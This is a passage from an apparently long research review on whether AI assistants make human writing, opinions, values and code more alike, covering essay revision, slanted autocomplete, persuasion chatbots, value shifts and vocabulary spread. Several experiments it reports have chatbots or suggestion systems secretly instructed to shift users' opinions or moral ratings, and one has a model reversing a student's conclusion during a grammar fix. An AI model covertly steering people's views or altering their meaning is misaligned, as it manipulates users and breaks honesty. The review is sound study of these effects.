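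The researchers then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the arrows for all three models were longer and pointed in much the same direction. The models' arrows ended in a region of the plot that contained no human essays, before or after revision. The models' revisions were more favourable to self-driving cars and less personal. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by about 40% to 60%, while the students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

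Some conclusions changed too. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the student's conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasize that meaning shifted even when they asked for minimal or grammatical edits, but their instructions weaken this claim. The "minimal" instruction was to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which invites large changes. The grammar instruction was narrower, and without the expert's comments its effect was far smaller. On one embedding measure, GPT-5 mini moved essays by 0.05 when it revised for grammar and by 0.24 when it rewrote them. Gemini moved them by 0.04 and 0.35, respectively.

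On another embedding measure, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the grammar-only shift for both models. Those comments discussed claims, evidence and reasoning, which conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar, so the models may have changed the content to follow them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models change meaning when they rewrite an essay, but weaker evidence that they do so when they only correct it.

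### An attractor outside the human range

This is the clearest case of reconstruction by the model among these experiments. Each model wrote a new version of a different essay each time, no writer selected among the results, and the changes had a consistent direction, all of which fits convergent transformation.

The direction of the arrows also indicates where the attractor lies. If the models had pulled essays toward the human average, the arrows would have pointed inward from all sides, with personal essays becoming less personal and impersonal ones more personal. When nearly all the arrows point the same way, either the attractor lies beyond most of the essays or the models are making the same change to each one.

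Suppose three human essays score -1, 0 and 1 for how impersonal they are. The table compares moving each score halfway to the human average, moving each halfway to an attractor at 2, and adding 1 to each.

| Essay | Before | Halfway to 0 | Halfway to 2 | Common shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | -1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Typical | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Impersonal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Range | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

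A pull toward 2 and a common shift both raise the average by 1 and take some essays beyond the human range, but only the pull brings the essays closer together. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the revised essays as less diverse, which favours the pull. Showing only that the essays moved in the same direction would not establish a pull. Fitting the telephone-game line to the essays' scores before and after revision would test for one directly, since a pull would give a slope below 1.

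An attractor outside the human range seems unlikely to come from imitating training text alone. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that tuning on human ratings is the cause. If raters prefer answers that are slightly more polished, emphatic or analytical than usual, tuning can push the model beyond what people normally write. This is plausible, but they did not compare tuned models with untuned ones. Padmakumar and He made that comparison and found that only the tuned model made essays more alike, though they did not examine whether it also moved the essays outside the human range.

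None of these students' essays fell in the empty region of the plot, but writing by newspaper columnists or policy analysts might. The models may therefore have been moving student prose toward a professional style. Even so, the attractor was not the average of the students' own writing.

Sourati and colleagues worried that prediction smooths over outliers, which would mainly affect people who write or think unusually. A pull toward the human average would indeed leave the typical essay in the table where it was. But with the attractor at 2, that essay moves a full point, and the essay already most like the model's own writing moves least.

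## Controlled experiments on opinions and values

An assistant can make a student's essay more favourable to self-driving cars without changing the student's opinion of them, so some experimenters have also asked writers what they think about the topic. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favourable to social media for some of these writers and critical of it for the others.

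### Opinions that follow the text

Compared with unaided writers, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Part of this effect came from haste, since people who finished quickly were affected most, but even those who spent four to six minutes on their post leaned in the direction of the assistant's slant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each slant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

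Jakesch and colleagues compared averages, but their figures allow a rough estimate of spread. If "no" counts as -1, "undecided" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the unaided writers' answers have a standard deviation of 0.82. The size of the shift implies that about a quarter of the people with the favourable assistant still answered "no", which gives a standard deviation of 0.81. The measure is crude because there were only three possible answers, but it suggests a common shift with almost no loss of spread. If half of a population used the favourable assistant and half the critical one, people would disagree more than before.

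Writers who seemed to disagree with the model also accepted fewer of its suggestions. This works against opinions becoming more alike, because a steady pull toward the assistant's position should move the people furthest from it the most. However, Jakesch and colleagues had to infer writers' earlier opinions from a question they asked after the task, when the assistant had already influenced the answers.

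*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others avoided this problem. In one of the follow-up's two experiments, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 generated suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of people who saw them shifted in the direction of the suggestions, while the control group's opinions did not shift. Since the control group also answered twice, regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation.

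The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, "and nothing helped". About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

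### Persuading oneself

The other experiment in the follow-up tested whether it matters how people encounter the arguments. All 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 favouring standardized testing as they typed, one read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing, and one wrote with neither. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

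Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations, all involving the writer's own text. People may infer their opinion from what they see themselves writing, which psychologists call self-perception. They may notice that their essay conflicts with their opinion and adjust the opinion. Or writing for one side may make that side's arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey. In all three, people reconstruct a view from their essay and what they already knew, rather than adopting the assistant's.

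The comparison with the list does not establish this. People who read the list also wrote an essay, so both groups could draw on their own text. They differed in how they encountered the arguments. Suggestions appear when a writer pauses to think of the next sentence, and they keep coming, whereas a reader can skim a list and forget it. A cleaner test would show a second group a replay of someone else's writing session, with the same suggestions at the same moments, and have that group write nothing. If the replay changed opinions as much as writing did, self-persuasion would not be needed to explain the change.

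Roughly 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among them. Williams-Ceci's wording is looser, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could describe an average over everyone. If Dolan's account is right, an assistant's suggestions can influence people who don't accept any of them.

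In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process by interviewing 19 people while replaying their sessions with a slanted assistant, and by analysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Many interviewees had stopped asking themselves what they thought and were instead judging whether they agreed with the next suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Warnings may fail because they prepare people to reject false claims, while these writers were accepting claims they found true but would not have chosen to make.

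Another writer accepted the assistant's general claim that social media connects people around the world, then supported it with a personal experience. A third disliked the favourable suggestions and argued against them, so the suggestions set the topic but did not persuade the writer.

The larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the essay, about two of which the writer had typed. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of typing something about it. Padmakumar and He, by contrast, found that the sentences people typed themselves did not become more alike, but their assistant had not been assigned a side.

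Some of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions. GPT-3 continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have received suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger causal evidence because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. The favourable and critical assistants led people to write about different topics, and each group covered a narrower range than the unaided writers.

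### When the assistant gives no advice

All these assistants had a side to support, but Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that suited both partners. Another had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for money and to care for a younger sibling. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a third of a standard values questionnaire, so nobody answered the same question twice.

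Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or advocate any values. The other 50 people read a fixed text that summarized the considerations already in the dilemma. An AI model had written this text by combining answers from the same three assistants.

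The questionnaire describes people and asks how much the participant resembles each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. It groups values into four families: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power, conservation (CO), which covers tradition and security, and self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for others. The first two concern a person's own interests and the last two their relations with other people. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, so that only relative priorities counted, and calculated

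personal focus = (4 OC + 3 SE)/7 − (5 CO + 5 ST)/10

Each family is weighted by the number of questions about it. After the conversations, personal focus had risen relative to the control group by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. People rated concern for others about as highly as before, but lower relative to their other values.

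The three assistants may share a lean toward the individualistic values of wealthy Western countries, the explanation Rahman and colleagues favour. But the conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and they required people to think aloud about a conflict between their own interests and other people's. Talking it through with a friend might have had the same effect, but no group in the experiment did this.

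By the next task, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between -0.06 and 0.08. About two-thirds of that change came from the assistants' users, whose personal focus fell again, and the rest came from the control group, whose personal focus kept rising. The users may therefore not have fully returned to their starting level.

### A shift without convergence

To measure spread, Rahman and colleagues treated each person's four scores as an arrow, whose direction shows which values the person ranks above others and whose length shows how strongly. People did not converge on which values they favoured. Immediately after the conversations, the arrows' directions were, if anything, slightly more varied than in the control group. People did become more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others. By the third task, the spread in the arrows' lengths had fallen, relative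 to the control group, by 39% of its initial value.

Their advice did not measurably converge either, although the models gave different users very similar replies. Each person's advice resembled their own conversation more than someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The longest run of words the advice shared with the model's messages averaged about one and a half content words. This is hard to reconcile with broadcast, but the experiment made broadcast difficult because the editor blocked pasting and the models were told not to give a recommendation that people could repeat.

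The control group also makes convergence hard to detect. Control participants with the same dilemma all read the same AI-written text. If reading any such text makes advice more alike, both groups would have converged, and comparing them would not show it. A group that received no AI text for the second dilemma would have revealed this.

The number of participants also limits the result. With 50 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the overall spread of values only if the spread changed by about a quarter or more. Several processes could cause the same average shift while changing the spread by about that much or less. The table shows three of them for a shift of 0.46 standard deviations, the figure for Claude.

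| What happens | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 0.46 | +0.46 | No change |
| Everyone moves 20% of the way to a point 2.3 above the average | +0.46 | Falls by 20% |
| A fifth of people adopt that point, the rest ignore it | +0.46 | Rises by 28% |

The first row can represent reconstruction in which every person's view changes by the same amount, as in Mesoudi's model of transformation. The second is a pull toward a distant attractor, like the one that seemed to lie outside the range of human essays. In the third, some people copy the assistant's position outright. Noise in the questionnaire would make the last two harder to detect. The experiment gives good evidence of a common, short-lived shift, but it cannot distinguish a uniform shift from a moderate pull toward an attractor.

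Selective copying could also have caused the shift without changing the spread. If the models raised more considerations of personal interest than people would have thought of alone, and each user adopted a different few, everyone's priorities could move the same way while their reasons stayed different. Researchers could check this by counting the considerations in each conversation and noting which reappear in the advice.

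### Deliberate persuasion

Experimenters have found larger effects when they instruct a chatbot to change people's minds. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below.

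Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, then to 4.7 two weeks later. Strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, then to 7.0. Neutral chats had no effect. People found the two kinds of chatbot equally convincing, so they probably didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Their views on how severely to punish the same acts changed less consistently.

These instructions amount to a pull toward the middle of the scale, and the gap between the average strict and lenient ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. But regression to the mean could produce the same narrowing, which would still be present two weeks later. The neutral chats are a weak check on this because the average rating of the cases in that condition started close to the midpoint. Sorting those cases into strict and lenient ones would have been a better check. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out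 regression to the mean. The follow-up included only 47 people, so the result needs repeating.

The neutral chats also did not test ordinary use, in which someone asks an assistant with no hidden agenda whether the manager did wrong. They were about non-moral subjects, so they show only that talking to a chatbot about something else does not change a moral judgment.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models, which were instructed to persuade by providing information, moved opinions further than champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes.

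The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An assistant answering a question can also make dozens of claims, so it may influence people in this way without any intention to persuade. In ordinary use, however, the claims may not all favour one side.

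Among people who opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to a model. A campaign that reached everyone with the same message could therefore reduce disagreement as well as shift the average. Rival campaigns with equally persuasive models could cancel each other out or push their audiences apart. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that models can also influence behaviour, such as signing petitions. Whether chatbots homogenize opinion, though, depends less on how persuasive they are than on whether most people hear the same side.

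### How long effects last

Five to ten months later, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the policies again. Among them, the effect of a single conversation with a model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In another experiment, reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), conversations with chatbots reduced polarization at first, but the main effects did not persist at follow-up.

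An effect that fades can still build up if people keep returning to the same assistant. Suppose each conversation moves a user a fraction *s* of the remaining distance to the assistant's position, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated effect fades before the next one. Let *y* be how far the user has moved, as a share of the original distance, when a new conversation begins. The process levels off when

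*y* = (1 − *f*)(*y* + *s*(1 − *y*))

which gives *y* = *s*(1 − *f*)/(*s* + *f* − *sf*). If all users respond alike, the differences between them shrink by the same share *y*.

Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that the effect fades by roughly 17% a month, if the rate is steady and the median of ten months is typical. At that rate, with *s* at 0.05, one conversation a month would eventually remove about a fifth of the differences between users, and one a week would remove about half. If 95% of each effect disappeared before the next conversation, the loss would be under 1%. The value shift that Rahman and colleagues measured faded within one session, so it may be closer to this last case.

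These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because few people discuss the same policy with an assistant every week, and later conversations may change their views less than the first. But the calculation shows why a single session is a poor guide to the effect of daily use.

### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) propose in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that an assistant's influence could last through belief offloading, in which a person relies on an AI system to form, maintain or revise a belief that then guides what they do. People have long offloaded memory in a similar way, by storing phone numbers and passwords in a device.

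The process has three conditions: uptake, formation, and integration. In uptake, the person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the assistant produced. In formation, they reason with the belief or act on it, and acting on it strengthens it. In integration, the belief continues to guide them in other situations long after the conversation, and may then affect related beliefs.

Guingrich and colleagues illustrate this with a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an assistant where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and the newcomer keeps shopping there. Other people come to associate the newcomer with a "posh" group the newcomer would not have chosen to join, and eventually the newcomer makes the same association. The assistant never argues for anything, but the habit it prompts changes how the newcomer sees themselves, much as writers may infer an opinion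 from their own essays.

Guingrich and colleagues think that because a few assistants serve so many people, a change to one model could shift beliefs across a population in one direction. Such a shift would not necessarily make people's beliefs less varied. Their article is conceptual and offers no measurements. The first condition is also hard to verify for any one person, since it depends on what they would have believed without the assistant.

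Experiments with control groups can test parts of the proposal. The slanted writing assistants changed participants' opinions on average, which meets the first condition. The shift in values also meets the first condition but probably not the third, because it faded by the next task. The small effect that remained months after Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations is a better candidate for integration, though nobody checked whether people had acted on their new opinions in the meantime. An experimenter could ask half the participants to act on their new view, for example by explaining it to a friend, and test whether they hold it longer than the other half.

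### The missing measurement

Few studies, if any, have followed many assistant users for months and measured whether their beliefs became more alike. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) leaves open whether effects on beliefs last and what repeated exposure does. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated chatbot sessions and found that they felt closer to the chatbot and told it more about themselves. This might make them easier to influence, but it is not a measure of belief.

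*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that over a month of conversations about misinformation, users' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their independent thinking stayed about the same. Users may have agreed more because they were learning from a model that is usually right. Greater agreement with the model also doesn't necessarily make users more alike on questions they never discussed with it.

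One obstacle is access to data. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of methods for studying people's use of AI over time, notes that private companies own much of the records of real conversations. Even complete records would show only what people typed to an assistant, not what they believe away from it.

Another obstacle is sample size. If answers follow a bell curve, comparing two groups of *n* people gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of spread only when the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations is at least about 2.8/√*n*. Detecting a 10% loss therefore takes about 700 people in each group, and a 5% loss about 3,000, while detecting an average shift of 0.4 standard deviations takes only about 100. Measuring the same people before and after reduces these numbers, but dropout over several months raises them again. An experiment large enough to detect a shift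 in the average can therefore miss a loss of spread that would matter across a whole population.

The control group is even harder to arrange, because its members would have to go without assistants for months, which few British undergraduates, for example, would now accept. Researchers could instead assign people to different assistants, or to the same assistant with different defaults, and see whether the views within each group converge on a different position. Otherwise they have to rely on records that begin before assistants were common.

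## Records of writing, speech and code since ChatGPT

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. Most of the datasets begin years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026.

### A narrower range of styles

They followed three of the datasets month by month from 2018: 318,490 short stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. Each text received a score for writing complexity, which combines the richness of its vocabulary with the average distance between grammatically linked words. The researchers then calculated the variance of the scores within each month. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

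The researchers fitted a line to each series, allowing it to jump and change slope at ChatGPT's release date. The slope turned downward or grew steeper in all three datasets, but variance dropped suddenly only in the Patch articles. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, mentions a sharp drop but not that it occurred in only one of the three datasets.

The sudden drop at Patch is also the hardest change to attribute to AI, because Patch's contributors would have had to take up ChatGPT almost at once. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector labelled as AI-written helped to predict later variance, beyond what the variance of earlier months predicted. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 months of history, which meant estimating about 40 numbers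 from about 60 months of data. Variance in the abstracts had been falling since 2018, and the monthly fall nearly tripled after ChatGPT's release.

The average complexity of the texts rose while the variance shrank, so writing seems to have both shifted in a common direction and become less varied.

An experiment on older texts supports a role for AI. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase them or improve their syntax and grammar. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction, but rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts. The researchers report significant falls of 21% to 50%, though one works out at about 18%.

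These percentages would be smaller on the scale used for opinions, the standard deviation. A 21% fall in variance lowers the standard deviation by 11%, and a 50% fall lowers it by 29%. If rewriting pulled every text toward the same level of complexity, it moved each one between a tenth and three-tenths of the way there.

Rewriting also obscured authors' traits. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict these traits from original texts, then applied the programs to rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for every trait. For speeches in the US Congress, predictions of which of four age groups a speaker belonged to became barely better than chance. Some of this loss may come from applying the programs to a style absent from their training data, and programs trained on rewritten texts might do better. But the programs also misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often than the reverse,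 and tended to classify authors as older, more often male and less empathetic than they were. Convergent transformation would skew the errors in this way, unlike random smoothing.

In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, but this difference was no longer detectable after rewriting. However, Facebook posts by people who cared strongly about moral purity still contained more religious words after being rewritten.

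### Whether the content survives

Sourati and colleagues conclude that models change a text's style but keep its core content. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise students' essays on self-driving cars and found that the meaning shifted in a consistent direction. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different measures and tasks.

Sourati and colleagues used embeddings to compare the content of each text with that of its rewritten version, and 87% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and judged nearly all of the pairs very similar. Both checks measure how far each text moved from its original, so they don't rule out that the texts became more alike in content. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two embeddings. Suppose the embeddings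 of two texts start 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, and rewriting turns each one 18 degrees toward the other. Each text still has a similarity of 0.95 to its original, but the similarity between the two has risen to about 0.91. This is the extreme case, since real texts would rarely move straight toward each other.

Embeddings can also fail to register a reversed conclusion, which matters for argumentative essays but not for most short stories, which have no conclusion to reverse. The instructions also differed, because the models that rewrote stories and abstracts did not have to act on an expert's comments. Light rewriting therefore seems to affect mostly style, with content more likely to change when the text argues for a position and the model is allowed to improve it.

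### Code that looks alike

Wording and ideas are hard to measure separately in prose, so Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied computer code, where the same method can appear under different variable names. Burtch collected 61,565 submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026 from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a given set of data and often publish their programs.

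One measure compared two programs by their words and symbols, giving more weight to rarer ones. The other used embeddings from a model trained to find code that does a similar job. Burtch checked both measures on 25 test programs, one for each combination of five methods and five ways of naming variables.

| Pair of test programs | Distance in syntax | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
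| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Before ChatGPT, the average distance in syntax between submissions to the same contest was steady at about 0.78. Afterwards it fell by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to roughly 9% by mid-2026. The distance in approach did not change significantly.

Approaches could still have converged as fast as syntax, because the 95% confidence interval for that second result runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006. Contests with more AI-style comments in the code also had less varied approaches, although the association was about half as strong as for syntax. An estimate of how many independent ways the submissions to a contest differ gives firmer support to Burtch's conclusion. This number fell for syntax, while for approach the confidence interval rules out more than a very slight decline.

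The convergence in syntax could have come from newcomers who rely on assistants, even if no one had changed how they program. To check this, Burtch compared only contestants who had submitted code before ChatGPT with their own earlier work. Their syntax also became more similar to their competitors', but their approaches did not.

Uniformity may be harmful even in a contest. Kaggle ranks entries on one set of data while a contest is running and on another, hidden set at the end. In contests where the published programs were more alike, other competitors' scores tended to drop further between the two rankings, perhaps because many people had fitted their programs to the same quirks of the visible data. Burtch treats this as only a correlation, since most of the differences in uniformity between contests reflect their subjects, not AI.

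### The delegation hypothesis

Burtch's explanation for the results is that people's choices stay varied except where they leave them to the assistant, which falls back on the model's defaults. For example, a contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables or how to load the data.

The details of the code fit this delegation hypothesis. Variable names, the choice of software libraries, and commands for handling data or drawing graphs became more uniform, but commands that call a machine-learning algorithm did not. Similarly, in the experiment where students planned stories and ChatGPT wrote them, the genres stayed as varied as in unaided writing.

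The hypothesis may also help explain why the already conventional submissions on Kaggle converged most, while the most distinctive ones stayed about as distinctive as before. A simple pull toward an attractor would have moved the most distinctive submissions furthest. If programmers who write unusual code delegate less, the assistant makes fewer of their choices. This is an interpretation, because Burtch did not see anyone's prompts. A direct test would randomly assign programmers to specify the algorithm, the variable names, both or neither, and check whether only the unspecified choices converge.

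People may not always delegate the same parts of their work. Kaggle rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed, so they have a reason to keep control of the method. A programmer who just wants a bug fixed may not care how the assistant does it, and users who think the model is better at the task than they are may let it choose the whole approach.

Some scientists already seem to delegate their judgment. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, where a detector classified 21% of reviews as AI-generated even though the rules forbade this. They selected about 9,000 papers with one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about a full point higher on average, and focused less on clarity and importance and more on reproducibility and scalability. Differences between papers cannot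 explain the gap, because both reviews concerned the same paper, but reviewers who break the rules to save time may be more lenient anyway, which might explain it.

The hypothesis also has a limit when people keep a choice for themselves. This protects the choice only if the model doesn't change it, and models changed some of the conclusions in the essays on self-driving cars.

### Seed 42

The clearest convergence on Kaggle is in the choice of random seed. Programs that use random numbers often start from this fixed value so that other people can reproduce the results. Almost any whole number will do, and hardly anyone cares which one is used. Programmers have long favoured 42, which is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

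When ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of the submissions that set a random seed used 42, and the share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month. After that it rose by about 1.2 points a month. (Burtch's text gives 0.92, but in the regression this is the amount added to the earlier monthly rise.) By May 2026 the share was 91.9%, compared with about 55% if the old rate had continued. Machine-learning programs on the code-sharing site GitHub show the same acceleration, with a share above 70% in early 2026. Burtch masked the seeds before measuring syntax, so they did not contribute to the convergence in syntax.

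All the explanations considered so far can apply to this case. Programmers first copied the number unchanged from tutorials and from each other, and chose it over other numbers for the joke. Models then learned the convention from their code. An assistant broadcasts it by adding 42 to a program whose author never thought about seeds. When an assistant replaces a user's 7 with 42 while tidying a program, it is reconstructing the program, with the old joke as a factor of attraction.

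A low sampling temperature alone could also amplify the convention. If 42 accounts for 42% of the seeds in a model's training data and every other number is much less common, the model may write 42 almost every time.

For broadcast to explain why 42's share is 91.9% rather than the 55% the old trend predicts, assistants would have to choose the seed in about 82% of the submissions that have one. This rough estimate assumes that assistants always pick 42 and that people who choose their own seed still pick it 55% of the time. Burtch's detector, which looks for AI-style comments, flagged only about 17% of submissions by mid-2026. If assistants chose the seed in 17% of cases, 42's share would be about 63%.

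The detector misses some AI use, since people can delete or rewrite comments. Assistants may also add seeds to programs that would otherwise lack them, which would raise the share of AI-written code among the submissions counted. Together these could explain the gap. But people may have picked up the habit from AI-written examples and now type 42 themselves, which would again be copying.

Experiments could separate these possibilities. To detect reconstruction by the model, researchers could give assistants programs with various seeds, ask for an unrelated change and see whether the seeds come back as 42. To detect broadcast, they could give assistants programs with no seed and count how often the assistants add one. To detect copying by people, they could ask programmers to write code without help and compare the programmers' seeds with those they used before 2022.

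### AI vocabulary in the news and in speech

Some of the words that models overuse have spread well beyond computer science. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 pre-ChatGPT news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. In 24 of the 34 languages, words with a similar meaning were among those the model most overused.

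Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their use rose in 26 languages and fell in 8, with an average rise of 15%. It rose by 71% in German and 25% in English, but fell by 30% in Japanese and 22% in Korean. The use of comparison words, which the model and people used equally often, fell by 4.5%.

The declines may be artifacts of the data. The news collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their source, so nobody can check whether it covered the same newspapers in both periods. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a shift associated with language models in Korean scholarly writing, which suggests that the decline in Korean news is not typical of the language. A change in which newspapers were covered could also have inflated some of the rises.

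Models from different companies favour partly different words. In English, Claude Haiku's word preferences were close to GPT's (a correlation of 0.85), but Gemini's were much less similar (0.46). Juzek used GPT because ChatGPT dominated the market in those years. If users spread out over several assistants, different words may become more common.

Speech is better evidence than written news that people have taken the words assistants favor into their own vocabulary, because a journalist may have pasted them in. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words such as "significant" were becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in paper abstracts. But speakers often prepare talks in writing, possibly with an assistant.

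Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided this problem by studying 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison by blending other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically credible for only 13.

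The researchers then tested whether a chatbot can cause such a change in one person. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

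This looks like copying, since the speaker repeats the chatbot's word unchanged. Yakura and colleagues point out that a chatbot composes a new answer for each user, as a storyteller does, so its sentences are reconstructions even though the words in them stay the same. The copying was not very selective, because people can hardly judge a word they do not notice adopting.

Selection against "delve" may have come later. Its use in podcasts peaked in mid-2024, about when the press was naming it as a sign of AI writing, and by early 2026 it had dropped below the level expected without ChatGPT. Less exposure to the word would only have returned it to that level, so some speakers probably began to avoid it. But OpenAI's newer models also stopped overusing the word and eventually used it less than people do, so speakers may partly have been imitating the models. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase"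 attracted less attention and stayed popular.

The spread of a word does not necessarily make people speak more alike. Suppose that 95% of speakers say "explore" and 5% say "delve". Two random speakers then choose the same word 90.5% of the time. If the share of "delve" rises by 44%, to 7.2%, they choose the same word only 86.6% of the time. Vocabulary becomes more uniform only once the AI's word has replaced most of the alternatives, as 42 has. The rise of "delve" is evidence that AI influences speakers and shifts them in the same direction, but not that their vocabulary has become less varied.

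Users also influence models. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, analysed 1,319 real conversations with GPT-4o, comparing each message with the one before it and with a random message from another conversation. The model adapted to its user's style mostly in its first replies, while users' pronoun use drifted toward the model's over later turns. In telephone calls between people, analysed for comparison, the speakers' styles tended to grow less alike. Because the model had already adapted to each user, users were drifting toward somewhat different styles, which would preserve some variety between them.

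### Cause and the mix of people and machines

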